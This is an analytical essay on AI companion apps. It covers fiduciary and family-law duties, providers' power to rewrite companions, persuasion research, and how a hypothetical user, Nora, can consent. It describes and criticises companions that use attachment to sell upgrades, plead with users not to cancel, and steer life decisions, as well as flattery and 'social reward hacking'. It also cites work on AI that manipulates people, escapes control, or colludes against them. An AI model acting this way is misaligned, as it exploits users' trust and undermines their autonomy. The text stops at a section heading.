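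Forkast reports that an August 2026 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI recommends a fiduciary duty for companies that develop and deploy AI agents. But Erickson notes that the law does not currently impose such a duty on conversational AI.

### The family-law alternative

Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law* begins with the user's experience of being in a relationship. Huntington argues that people attach to AI companions much as they attach to each other, and that this makes them vulnerable to abuse and exploitation. The paper doesn't claim that the AI loves them back. Governments already have reasons to support good relationships and to limit the damage from bad ones, and Huntington thinks the same reasons apply to relationships with AI.

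Family law also has experience reducing the power imbalances that allow harmful relationships to continue. In Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, Huntington says that users feel they are in a relationship with a chatbot but are "actually in a relationship with a tech company". The article suggests that regulators ask whether users can leave, whether companies tell them clearly that the care is synthetic, and what protects them from coercive intimacy. Huntington is also sceptical of relying on disclosure, because people can become attached to a companion they know is not human.

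The two approaches would catch different problems. Rules modelled on family law would clearly apply to a companion that insults its user and tries to cut her off from her friends, whether or not the provider profits from the abuse. If a delightful companion gradually sells her more than she needs, that is easier to criticise as a breach of loyalty. The family-law approach also more easily accommodates a partner with wants of its own, since people don't expect spouses to be selfless.

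### A lover's own interests

A fiduciary should want nothing from the relationship beyond agreed pay, but human lovers want a great deal from each other. A man may ask his girlfriend to turn down a job abroad because he would miss her, and he does not betray her by asking. Many people would not feel loved by a partner who considered only their interests. Lange cites an argument by the legal scholar Ethan Leib that friendship itself creates fiduciary obligations, but even a devoted friend may ask for favours.

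The duties are best assigned to the provider, so the companion can still have a personality. It can prefer one film to another, disagree with the user or tease her about her cooking. But the provider may not use the companion's apparent wishes to get money or time that she would not otherwise give. When the companion asks her to stay, the provider gains, and the conversation may never mention it. With a human lover, she knows whose wish it is, and he can offer something in return, such as moving abroad with her.

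This answer leaves many cases unclear, because almost anything that makes a companion lovable also helps to sell subscriptions. Many design choices fall somewhere between making a companion worth paying for and using someone's love to extract payment. The answer also assumes that current companions have no interests of their own. If they did, a companion's plea might be sincere, and the provider would have to balance its duties to the companion against its duties to the user.

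### Deciding what is good for the user

A provider that must serve a user's interests needs some view of what those interests are, and it may start to impose that view on her. In Erickson's example, a user asks which vape to buy, and an overprotective system refuses because vaping is unhealthy. Erickson thinks a fiduciary system could mention the risks and then give the information, acting as an adviser rather than a moral authority, while still refusing to help with egregious acts. Its response would depend on how severe, likely and immediate the harm is, and on whether it falls on other people.

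Lange uses the duty of good faith to limit paternalism. Suppose a provider changes its assistant to push back more often because it sincerely thinks this is better for people. It has no commercial conflict, since it expects to lose engagement, and it announces and explains the change in advance. Lange thinks the provider still wrongs existing users, because they signed up for an assistant and not for the provider's idea of a good life. Some of them had also set up the assistant to behave differently. The provider should at least consider making the change optional. Changes needed to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect children are different, provided that safety is the provider's real reason.

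Flattery is a hard case for this position. Lange regards constant flattery from Nora's companion as a breach of candour and the training that produced it as a breach of loyalty, so the provider ought to correct it. But Nora may enjoy being flattered and see the correction as interference. Lange admits that someone has to judge whether a user has a settled preference or can't see what is happening to her, and suggests that independent reviewers check the provider's judgement. Their review would help expose commercial motives, but they might still misunderstand what Nora wanted.

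The duty of care has a similar drawback. To detect harm that builds up over months, a provider often has to analyse many users' conversations. Lange argues that the provider must look for such harm, and breaches its duty if it misses harm it could have known about. But Lange also acknowledges that this closer monitoring gives the provider more power over users.

### Before Nora's three decisions

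If the provider did owe Nora these duties, they would have applied before each of her decisions, whatever she then chose.

| Duty | The upgrade | The job | The stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Don't use her attachment to sell the plan | Don't steer her towards whatever keeps her using the app | Don't train the companion to talk users out of leaving |
| Care | Check whether late-night offers lead to purchases people regret | Find out what she wants from the job, and look at both sides | Look for signs that companions are crowding out the rest of users' lives |
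| Candour | State the price and don't claim feelings without good evidence | Tell her if the advice covers only one side | Tell her how to cancel and what will happen to her data |
| Good faith | Don't use what she confided to time a sales message | Leave the provider's idea of a good life out of it | Don't keep her, or push her out, on the strength of that idea |

The app could have acceptably offered the premium plan by listing its price and how much more the companion would remember, then leaving Nora to decide whether to buy it. If the provider trained the companion to sell upgrades by appealing to users' attachment, the provider would have been disloyal even if the longer memory was worth $70 a month to her. She agreed to the price, but that doesn't mean she knowingly agreed to such training.

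Fiduciary law may also require a disloyal fiduciary to give up the profit even if the other person lost nothing, as it did with the trustee of the market lease. This remedy could matter a great deal if a provider made a small sum from each of a million users, few of whom could prove undue influence.

The companion could advise her against the job, since an honest adviser may conclude that someone should stay at home. But it should have included the strongest reasons for going, or made clear that it had only looked for reasons against. A human boyfriend might have opposed the move because he would miss her, but the companion had no such reason, because it could have gone abroad on her phone. If it argued against the job because its training rewarded keeping users in their routines, the provider was disloyal. If it was only echoing her own nerves, the failure was one of care and candour.

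Her attempt to leave is the clearest case. Her leaving would cost the provider $70 a month, and the companion used a year of shared memories to reverse her decision. A lover may plead like this once without doing anything terrible, but someone with a duty of loyalty may not do it to keep a paying client. The companion could have said a warm goodbye instead.

If cancelling would delete the history of the relationship, Nora needed to know, but hearing this during the goodbye might have pressed her to stay as effectively as any plea. The provider could have reduced the pressure by letting her take the history with her, as Lange recommends for users who leave after a major change to the system.

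Therapists, unlike lovers, also have a duty to end the relationship in some circumstances. US psychologists must do so when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs therapy or that it is harming her. If a provider owed Nora a similar duty, and the relationship really was taking up too much of her life, the provider would have had to help her leave.

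## Who holds the power among user, system and provider

Nora can rename her companion, rewrite much of its personality, ignore it for a month or delete it, and it can do none of these things to her. An opponent of the asymmetry argument, which treats Nora as the weaker partner, could therefore say that the companion is more like a servant than a dominant partner. Its skill at arguing would then matter little, because Nora decides whether it gets to argue.

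### The user's control

Holdier and Weirich argue in *AI Romance and Misogyny* that companion apps offer "relational invulnerability", an ongoing immunity from romantic rejection. The companion never loses interest or gets tired, and it answers every message. On Replika, a user can turn a friendship into a romance by pressing a button, without first raising the subject with the companion. A user who is still not satisfied can complain to customer service or post a bad review. People in human relationships don't owe their partners this much satisfaction and control.

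Holdier and Weirich think that selling a partner whom the customer controls ranks real women as inferior, because most of these companions are feminine. They object that the user has too much power, which is nearly the opposite of the worry about Nora.

Most companions also cannot end the relationship. Weijers (2025), in the conference talk *Captive friends*, denies that this rules out friendship. People stuck in a room together forever, like the characters in Sartre's play *No Exit*, could still be friends if they enjoyed each other's company and wished each other well. But Weijers thinks having a partner who can't leave may encourage abuse, which is bad for the user's character and for the people she meets later. He proposes requiring that companions be able to leave abusive users after a warning.

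An AI companion that can't leave can't credibly threaten to, so it lacks a common source of pressure between human lovers. Weijers's proposal would let it leave and so give it some of that pressure to use, which is a reason to limit departures to cases such as abuse.

Many users describe themselves as in charge. One woman interviewed by Pang and colleagues compared herself to a film director and her companion to an actor, whose lines she rewrote when he didn't follow the story. Another called her relationship "master-servant" and enjoyed bullying her companion until it apologised. In *'My Dataset of Love'*, Wang, Pang and Hui (2025) interviewed 12 people with AI partners and found that the human was usually dominant. Even when a companion acted jealous or took the lead, this often reflected what the user wanted. One woman liked telling her companion about her real-world crushes because its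 jealousy made the conversation more flirtatious. A possessive message is therefore weak evidence that the companion is dominant, unless we know the user didn't ask for it.

### Users who stop using their control

In the same interviews, some people gave up this control as they became more attached. Six of the 30 people in the study by Pang and colleagues had deleted the written instructions that set their companion's personality, because they wanted to treat it as independent. One said even giving it instructions had begun to feel like bullying. A man felt that abandoning his companion would be irresponsible.

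Wang and colleagues describe a woman who consulted her companion before moving it to another platform, and four other people who discussed decisions with theirs. Another woman used to threaten to replace her companion if it performed badly. She felt guilty when it answered that it understood and would always be waiting for her. The two studies come from the same team and seem to share some interviewees, so they aren't independent evidence.

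A few users seem to hand over authority altogether. One woman interviewed by Pang and colleagues said that her companion demanded commitments from her, that she often found herself apologising to it, and that she felt she was losing her sense of agency. Another woman's companion told her that she only appeared to be in control "because you cannot truly leave me".

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who called the system "Master", asked its permission to speak and deferred to it about relationships and money. The researchers were looking for such conversations, so their examples don't show how common this is. Some were role-play, in which the user playing the submissive part may also have written the scene.

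A person has the formal power to end a relationship if nobody can stop her, and the practical ability if she can also bring herself to do it and bear the consequences. Most adults have the formal power to stop speaking to their mothers, but many could not go through with it. A delete button gives Nora only the formal power, and some people who wanted to leave their AI companions have found that this was not enough.

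But declining to use a power is different from being unable to use it. A husband who could read his wife's diary but never would still has the power to read it. The people who deleted their companions' instructions may be like him, since they could write new ones. The woman who kept apologising is more worrying, because what was happening continued even though she disliked it.

### The third party

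Nora's control also has limits that she doesn't set. Lange argues that most discussion of AI companions leaves out the provider, although the provider has more power over the relationship than either of the apparent partners. He proposes three conditions that the norms of friendship and love presuppose:

- Independence: what each partner contributes comes from that partner and not from an outsider's specifications.
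- Non-control: no outsider can decide or change at will how either partner treats the other.
- Non-substitutability: no outsider can replace either partner while the relationship carries on.

Human friends normally meet all three conditions, but an AI companion meets none of them. A friend's upbringing shaped her, but her kindness is still her own, and nobody else can take it away. An AI companion's provider specifies its manner and its limits, can rewrite both, and can swap the underlying model overnight while the name and the chat history stay the same. The user cannot hold the provider to account for these changes within the relationship. Lange calls this "unilateral relationship revision power".

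Lange gives three cases in which users discovered this power. In February 2023 the company Luka removed sexually explicit role-play from Replika, and people who had known their companions for months or years found them cold and distant. During 2023 and 2024 Character.AI tightened its content filters, and familiar characters became evasive or stopped playing their parts. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed harmful ideas, and OpenAI reversed the change within days.

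GPT-4o's later history shows more of what a provider can do. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it after users protested. The next month, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. A woman who thought of GPT-4o as her partner might therefore have had a different model answer her when she was upset. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

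The premium plan Nora upgraded to preserves more of her conversations with the companion, but not the companion itself. If the provider replaces the model next month, a different system will use the saved conversations.

Lange compares the provider to Cyrano de Bergerac, who hides under a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane knew, she could not hold Christian responsible for words that weren't his, or reach Cyrano by speaking to Christian. In the same way, Nora can reproach her companion after an update, but the companion didn't make the change. She can write to the provider, which may apologise or even reverse the update, but it will answer her as a customer.

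Lange thinks it is wrong to build a product that leads people to expect commitment from a partner while keeping the power to rewrite that partner. Lange does not think the power is wrong in itself, since a novelist has complete control over a character whom readers love. The combination is, for Lange, a weighty reason against such products, though other considerations could outweigh it. The reason is weaker for a general chatbot whose users start the romance themselves, but it still applies if the provider could foresee such romances and does nothing about them.

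Lange argues that the app's design produces the expectations even in users who know a company runs it. This seems right about some users and wrong about others. One woman in the study by Pang and colleagues scolded her companion for making promises she knew it couldn't keep, and she expected to move on when she got bored, so it is hard to see what the provider led her to expect. But others were badly shaken when GPT-4o disappeared. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, quotes one user who wished for a chance to say goodbye and another who blamed the company rather than the model, writing "This feels cruel, Sam", apparently to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

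### Power that nobody has to use

A provider could release a harmful update even if it never does. Republican political theory (unrelated to the American party) treats such unused power as a threat to freedom. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices, at will and with impunity. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because he is left alone only for as long as the master pleases. Someone who constantly praises a bad-tempered spouse to keep the peace is in a similar position.

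*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes the providers of companion apps in much the same way. Providers can alter a companion's personality or add new charges without the user's consent, and only the user can get hurt in the relationship. That fits the first two parts of Pettit's definition quite well.

It is less clear whether providers can do this without consequences. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in the campaign to keep GPT-4o. The protests of August 2025 brought the model back, but only for six months. Nora could not start a campaign like that alone, especially on a small app.

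The campaign also suggests that users' attachment can partly protect a system from its provider. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can happen even if the model has no desire to survive.

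The main difficulty with the idea of domination is that it may cover too much. A café can close and a television network can cancel a series, but neither dominates its customers in any troubling sense. Pettit's definition partly avoids this problem because it counts only more or less intentional attempts to worsen someone's choices as interference. Retiring an expensive model would not usually qualify, but tripling the price for the most attached users might. A provider that could impose such a price increase whenever it liked would have dominating power even if it never did so.

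Removing all such power may also be impossible. Simpson argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that citizens strong enough to resist their government would also be strong enough to dominate any individual among them. Similarly, if most of an app's users could overrule the provider, they could also make it remove a feature that a minority loved. It therefore makes more sense to ask how far a provider's power can be checked than to demand that nobody have any.

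Hamilton discusses a claim by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will. If that is true of AI companions, then Nora's companion doesn't dominate her, however well it argues, but the provider may dominate her through it.

### Employers, families and churches

Outsiders influence human partners too. An employer can post a husband abroad, parents can turn their son against his fiancée, and a church can tell a woman to leave a man who has lost his faith. If these relationships are still genuine, it isn't obvious why a provider's influence over an AI partner should be worse.

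Lange answers with the example of a nanny. The parents set her hours and duties, and can ask her to be gentler at mealtimes, but they can't rewrite her temperament. If they find her too cold, they have to hire someone else. Employers and therapists also have only partial influence, and the people they influence can resist. In the church example, the church needs the woman to obey, and the man she loves can try to talk her out of it. An AI companion can't refuse an update, and its user gains nothing by pleading with it.

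The contrast is less sharp in extreme cases. A sect that controls its members' friendships, beliefs and marriages has almost as much power over them as a provider has over an AI companion, and a husband who has submitted to it may change as abruptly as a Replika companion did. But most people would blame the sect for what it did to the marriage. The comparison makes Lange's criticism of providers look stronger, because few people would defend the closest human parallel.

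### Where to aim the asymmetry argument

The user's control does not remove the persuasive gap, because it mostly covers other things. Being able to unplug a chess computer mid-game doesn't make its owner any better at chess. Nora can choose whether her companion is shy or sarcastic, but she did not train the underlying model.

She also has to notice a problem before she can use her control to fix it. Telling the AI to present both sides of every decision might well have helped her think about the job abroad, but she would first have had to suspect that she needed this. Her control matters more when she tries to leave. She could have pressed the delete button at any point in that conversation, which makes it harder to argue that she was trapped, although the plea could still have pressured her.

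| Power | Nora | Companion | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the relationship | Yes, if she can bring herself to | Usually not | Yes |
| Change the companion's personality | Within the provider's limits | No | Yes |
| Choose the words that persuade | In her own messages | In every reply | In advance, through training and instructions |
| Profit from her choices | Only if they turn out well for her | No | Yes |

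The system therefore has the persuasive skill, while the provider has the financial motive to use it against Nora and the power to prevent that. Premise 1 of the asymmetry argument is about ability, so it should continue to refer to the system. Complaints about how that ability is used should mostly go to the provider.

The provider's power to revise the companion doesn't by itself invalidate Nora's consent. She can validly subscribe to a companion that may change, just as people validly rent homes that the landlord may sell. Her consent would be more doubtful if she had paid only because the provider led her to believe that the companion would never change.

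The argument also has to cover companions that no provider controls. Lange accepts that his criticism does not apply to a companion that runs on the user's own computer under her control, because no outsider can revise it. Pang and colleagues interviewed a user who had built such a companion with her girlfriend. After the couple broke up, she asked the companion to be her girlfriend instead, and it refused. Soon afterwards its files stopped working, which she attributed to its distress over the break-up. She got it running again, it still refused, and she came to think of it as family. She could have rewritten it to say yes, but she let its answer decide what kind of relationship they had. She has no company to blame, so whether that outcome was really her choice depends on how the system influenced her.

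## What changes as systems become more capable

AI companions will probably keep getting more capable, which would widen the gap between Nora and her companion and make premise 1 of the asymmetry argument easier to defend. Whether that would make her choices less valid depends on which abilities grow and how companions use them.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest experiment on this question. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about political issues from a list of 707. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the listener.

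| What the researchers changed | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies, with open models | 2.3 |
| The same software, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Extra training on successful conversations, with open models | 0.3 (could be chance) |
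| An instruction to lead with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Larger models persuade better, but the gains are slow. Each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.6 points, and at that rate doubling a 12-point effect would take about 35 million times as much computation. The two versions of GPT-4o differ by slightly more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase. They were probably the same size, so the difference presumably comes from OpenAI's later training.

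The software that picked replies was a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of one small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the earlier GPT-4o. A companion can therefore be persuasive without running on the newest or largest model, and a provider could build similar software from its own chat logs, using upgrades and cancellations in place of opinion ratings.

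Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the later GPT-4o was told to lead with information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to be a side effect rather than the reason people changed their minds, since telling a model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, and people who initially disagreed by 26.5, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

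Studies disagree about which kind of training helps. Dalmiere and colleagues trained a small open model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive texts. Training it next on persuasive arguments increased the attitude change it produced by 73%. A last stage, which taught it to favour more persuasive arguments over less persuasive ones, had no detectable further effect. In the larger experiment, training on successful examples made almost no difference, but choosing among replies helped. A model that has just been trained on conspiracy websites may have more to learn about arguing than one already trained for conversation.

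### Newer models and a possible ceiling

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, talking to AI raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their two experiments are hard to compare directly because the models argued for the same side with everyone in August 2025, but against each person's own view in November. Grok 4 took part in both, so its results can serve as a rough baseline. The table shows how many percentage points further than Grok 4 each of the other models shifted people on immigration and the minimum wage.

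| Developer | Lead over Grok 4 in August | Lead over Grok 4 in November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 3.6 and 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 7.3 and 6.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.1 and 1.4 | Gemini 3: 3.2 and 2.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.2 and −1.0 | GPT-5: 3.8 and 3.8 |

All three developers' newer models were more persuasive than Grok 4 by a wider margin than their older ones were. This suggests that newer models persuade somewhat better, though the margins of error are wide and Gemini 2.5 Flash was a lighter model than Gemini 3. The best way to instruct them also changes. Telling models to lead with information made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11.

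There are signs that making models larger will not make their single messages much more persuasive. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), an experiment with 25,982 people, found sharply diminishing returns to model size. Larger models seemed to do better mostly because they stayed coherent and on topic, and the published version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, adds that the best models already did so as well as the test could measure. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversations with AI are 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages, and that they continued to become more persuasive as model size increased.

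Any limit on how persuasive conversations can become may depend more on people than on models, since according to some theories of communication, people can only be persuaded so far. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a test of whether AI progress on tasks with checkable answers extends to tasks without them, and finds no sign of it outside experiments so far. The evidence fits a fairly slow rise in persuasiveness with no clear ceiling yet, though none of these studies covers the models of late 2026.

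### Gradual growth, a threshold or no growth

Consent is usually either valid or not, because the provider either may charge Nora's card or may not. The moral problem might still grow gradually with the gap, since the number of her choices that are open to doubt can increase, and so can the care her provider should take. Each gain in her companion's skill would make a few more of her choices depend on what it says, but no single new model would leave her unable to consent. This gradual change fits the average results well.

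Beyond some level of capability, the human partner might be unable to check anything the companion says. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. If a companion's reasons became too numerous or too difficult to inspect, its influence would no longer be persuasion in this sense, even if every reason were good.

Many people may already have crossed this threshold in one respect. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. But someone who can't check a claim during a conversation can often check it afterwards, just as people who don't understand the physics behind a weather forecast can still see whether it rained. Nora can look up rents in the new city, talk to her father's doctor or visit for a week. The more worrying threshold is the point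 at which she can't notice a mistake even from its results, because the companion has also changed the standards she uses to judge them.

A wider gap might also make no difference, because people can distrust sources they cannot assess. If a lawyer could argue either side of a case convincingly, a listener learns little about which side is right from finding him convincing. A sensible listener would give his arguments less weight as his skill grew, so the extra skill would gain him nothing.

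There is a little evidence that people resist in this way. Moore and colleagues studied 32 conversations and reanalysed 750 debates from Salvi's experiment. In both, messages that relied more on authority tended to be less persuasive. But Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

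Distrusting her AI partner would protect Nora from bad advice about the job only by making her ignore good advice as well, and she might reasonably want a partner whose opinions matter to her.

The evidence on current systems best fits gradual growth. A threshold is more plausible for large decisions that change what a person cares about, because afterwards she has no independent result to check.

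### Adults and children

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's interests. The adult's advantage could come from greater knowledge, better reasoning, more skill at psychological manipulation, or a willingness to ignore ethical limits. The paper is about AI systems that escape human control, not romance, but the comparison seems to support premise 3. If a child cannot validly consent to what a clever adult proposes, perhaps Nora cannot validly consent to what a far cleverer companion proposes.

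A child's incapacity doesn't depend on who is asking. A six-year-old can't validly agree to surgery or sign a lease, even if the person proposing it is no cleverer than she is. Nora can do both, and she falls short only in comparison with her AI companion. If that were enough to make her incompetent, the release of a better model could make every adult in the country incompetent, though nothing about them had changed.

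We also let adults decide for children because adults can usually judge better. If Nora couldn't decide for herself, another person deciding for her would be just as outmatched by the companion, and handing the decision to an AI system would give AI even more control over her life.

The comparison with children is partly justified. Children often can't tell that someone is steering them, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that AI might find ways of manipulating people that nobody has learned to recognise, much as AI systems found Go moves that the best players had not imagined. Go programs can play millions of games against themselves and see immediately who won. A persuasive AI has to wait for real people to respond, but a popular companion app gets millions of responses every day. Children also grow up and close the gap with adults, while the gap between Nora and her AI partner may keep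 widening. These are good reasons to restrict what the AI may do, as we restrict adults' dealings with children, without treating its user as a child.

### A partner who could make her glad of any life

A companion with good goals raises a harder question about consent than the AI systems with bad goals that worry Bengio and colleagues. Suppose Nora, at 40, has a companion that aims only to benefit her, never says anything false, and predicts her reactions very accurately. She has to choose between three incompatible options: taking a demanding post abroad, adopting a child near her family, and giving up her profession to join a small religious community.

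A woman might be deciding whether to emigrate, adopt a child or join a community, with an AI companion that can say many true things in favor of each. If the companion spends the next month talking about what she could achieve abroad, she will go, and ten years later she will say that home would have stifled her. If it talks instead about how happy she is with her nephews, she will adopt, and ten years later she will feel sorry for her earlier self, who nearly emigrated. A month of talking about the community would work just as well, and the companion can accurately predict all of these outcomes before it begins.

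Normally, being glad of a choice years later is some evidence that it was right. Suppose each of the three lives is equally likely to be the one that suits Nora best. Suppose also that she has a 90% chance of being glad of the life abroad if it suits her best, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The chance that it suits her best and she is glad is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. The chance that it doesn't and she is glad anyway is 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. If she goes and is glad, the probability that she chose the best life is therefore 0.3 out of 0.5, or 60%.

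Now suppose the companion can make her glad of her choice 95% of the time, regardless of which life suits her best. Her gladness is then no evidence that she chose well, and the probability that she did stays at one in three.

A defender of the companion could reply that being glad of one's life is a large part of what makes it good, so all three lives might be good and the companion does her no harm by picking one. This reply addresses how well her life goes, but not who chose it. Theories that base autonomy on whether she endorses her desires, or on how those desires arose, don't settle who chose it either if the companion can also make her content with the way it persuaded her.

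Later approval was never perfect evidence, because people adapt without any help, as when they grow fond of a town they moved to for work. But in ordinary life, nobody picks the outcome for them knowing that they will approve of whatever is picked.

No experiment has shown that an AI system can do anything like this. Nora probably has convictions that no selection of true statements would change. The case matters because it involves no lies, threats or bad intentions, and something still seems wrong.

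### Silence, chance and her earlier views

The companion could say nothing about the three lives, but it can also predict what she will do if it stays silent. Perhaps her father will call on Sunday sounding frail, and she will stay. If the companion foresees this and keeps quiet, it has allowed the call to determine her choice when it could have intervened. That seems less bad than talking her into staying, because her father's health is part of her life and nobody selected it to influence her. Still, the companion can't claim to be neutral. A human friend who stays out of it has a better claim, because she doesn't know which choice her silence will favor.

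Refraining works better if Nora makes it a rule before the companion can tell what its silence would lead to. If they agree in January that it won't advise her on where to live, it isn't staying silent in June to steer her toward a particular result. The drawback is that she loses an adviser that might have noticed something important, such as a bad clause in the employment contract.

If the companion tossed a coin to decide which life to argue for, its preferences would no longer affect the result, but its influence still would. Nora could spend decades in a life the coin had selected, believing she had chosen it. Making the best case for each of the three lives and randomising only the order would be easier to defend, because the companion's preference couldn't decide which one she heard about last.

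An advantage of deferring to the views she held before they met is that the companion can't have shaped them. But she may never have thought about adopting when she was 30, and she is entitled to have changed her mind by 40. The companion would also have to interpret what she used to say. If she once wrote that she wanted an adventure, any of the three lives might qualify.

It would be better to ask her in advance how she wants to make big decisions than what she wants to choose. She could ask to hear the case for each option, to talk to her sister before hearing the companion's opinion, and to wait a month. The companion should also tell her that it could probably make her glad of any of the three options. It could still influence her, but she would know that and would have had a say in how much influence to allow.

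### A partner who improves her reasoning

The ability to find the argument that will persuade Nora is closely related to the ability to find the mistake in her reasoning. A more capable companion could notice that she is judging all moves by one lonely winter, work out what the new salary would be worth after rent, or make the case for going better than she can. The gap in premise 1 would then be larger than ever, but Nora would become better at noticing and resisting bad influence, contrary to premise 2.

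Some evidence supports this hope. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that larger models made more accurate claims than smaller ones with the same conversational training. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders they tested, though others were far less accurate. They also cite experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs and others in which it talked people into them. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British trade association techUK, says that in real-world settings AI may increase belief in misinformation no more than people's own internet searches do.

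Whether companions develop in this direction depends on what providers train them to do. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, models tended to be more persuasive when they urged people to take action and less persuasive when they acknowledged uncertainty and trade-offs. These are only correlations, and a model may hedge more when the listener is already resisting. But a provider that trained its companion on whatever got users to act might well train it out of acknowledging uncertainty and trade-offs, which are habits of a good adviser.

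### A second opinion from another AI

Nora could also ask a different AI system to examine her companion's advice. This second system could draw on as much information as the companion does, read forty claims as easily as three, and point out what the companion had left out, which is hard for her to notice alone. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI that might suit this role. It would explain evidence and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own, and one proposed use is checking other AI systems. Such a system would not aim to keep her as a customer, although the company selling it might.

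The companion might persuade the adviser too. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Aiello, 2026), seven models exchanged answers on language tasks and often abandoned their own answers after a single message from a model that disagreed. Larger models were no better at resisting, and small ones could be just as persuasive. This suggests that a small adviser could persuade and resist persuasion as well as a powerful companion, but that it should reach its own view before reading the companion's arguments. The tasks did not involve careers or relationships, so advice on those subjects would need its own test.

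The companies behind AI advisers keep their power even when the advisers compete. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a dispute have equally good AI, the suppliers can still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If the same company supplied Nora's companion and her adviser, the second opinion would be worth much less. Bengio and colleagues add that future AI systems with goals might cooperate at people's expense if doing so served those goals.

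With a second adviser, Nora would still have to judge between two skilled persuaders, and could end up with twice as much to read and no better idea of what matters. She also wouldn't approach them on equal terms, because she loves one and has only just started using the other. Courts have found with independent solicitors that good advice doesn't always free someone from another person's influence. A second adviser would have helped Nora most with the job, where the companion gave her only one side. It could have done less about her decision to stay, because she had already made the case for leaving herself.

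## Safeguards and the objection from paternalism

A second adviser leaves Nora's companion as capable as before and changes only the conditions under which it influences her. Most proposed safeguards work similarly. To judge them, we need some idea of what an acceptable relationship between such unequal partners looks like.

### What an unequal relationship needs

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, look for a minimum that any relationship between a person and an AI assistant should meet, and leave people free to decide what they want beyond it. They take four values from human relationships:

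- Benefit: the relationship does the person some good, and its burdens don't consistently outweigh its benefits.
- Flourishing: she can still develop into the kind of person she wants to be.
- Autonomy: she acts on motives of her own, without undue outside influence.
- Care: the stronger party pays attention to her needs and takes responsibility for meeting them.

None of these values requires equality. Care even presupposes inequality, since the person giving care usually has power over the person receiving it. Manzini and colleagues apply the value of care to developers, because an AI system may only simulate concern. A developer should plan for what would happen to people who rely on its assistant if it withdrew the product.

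The values can conflict, as when a companion that always agrees with Nora gives her pleasant evenings but no practice in being contradicted. Manzini and colleagues want assistants to support personal growth for people who want it, but they warn against assistants that paternalistically make decisions at odds with a user's own idea of her interests.

A companion could also meet all four standards on any one evening and still fail over a year. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes judging an AI system over the whole developing relationship. Developers usually treat what a person wants as fixed and use her feedback to measure whether the AI has provided it. In a long relationship, the AI can change both what she wants and how she rates the AI.

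Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to raise a short-term score, such as conversation length, at the expense of a person's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a companion learned that sad remarks kept Nora talking, the provider could mistake her long conversations for satisfaction.

Users' contentment is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works. A provider could also check whether users see their friends as often as when they signed up, but someone would have to decide how much of a decline matters. Kirk and colleagues leave open how to weigh a user's present wishes against her future wellbeing.

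### Seven safeguards and how they fail

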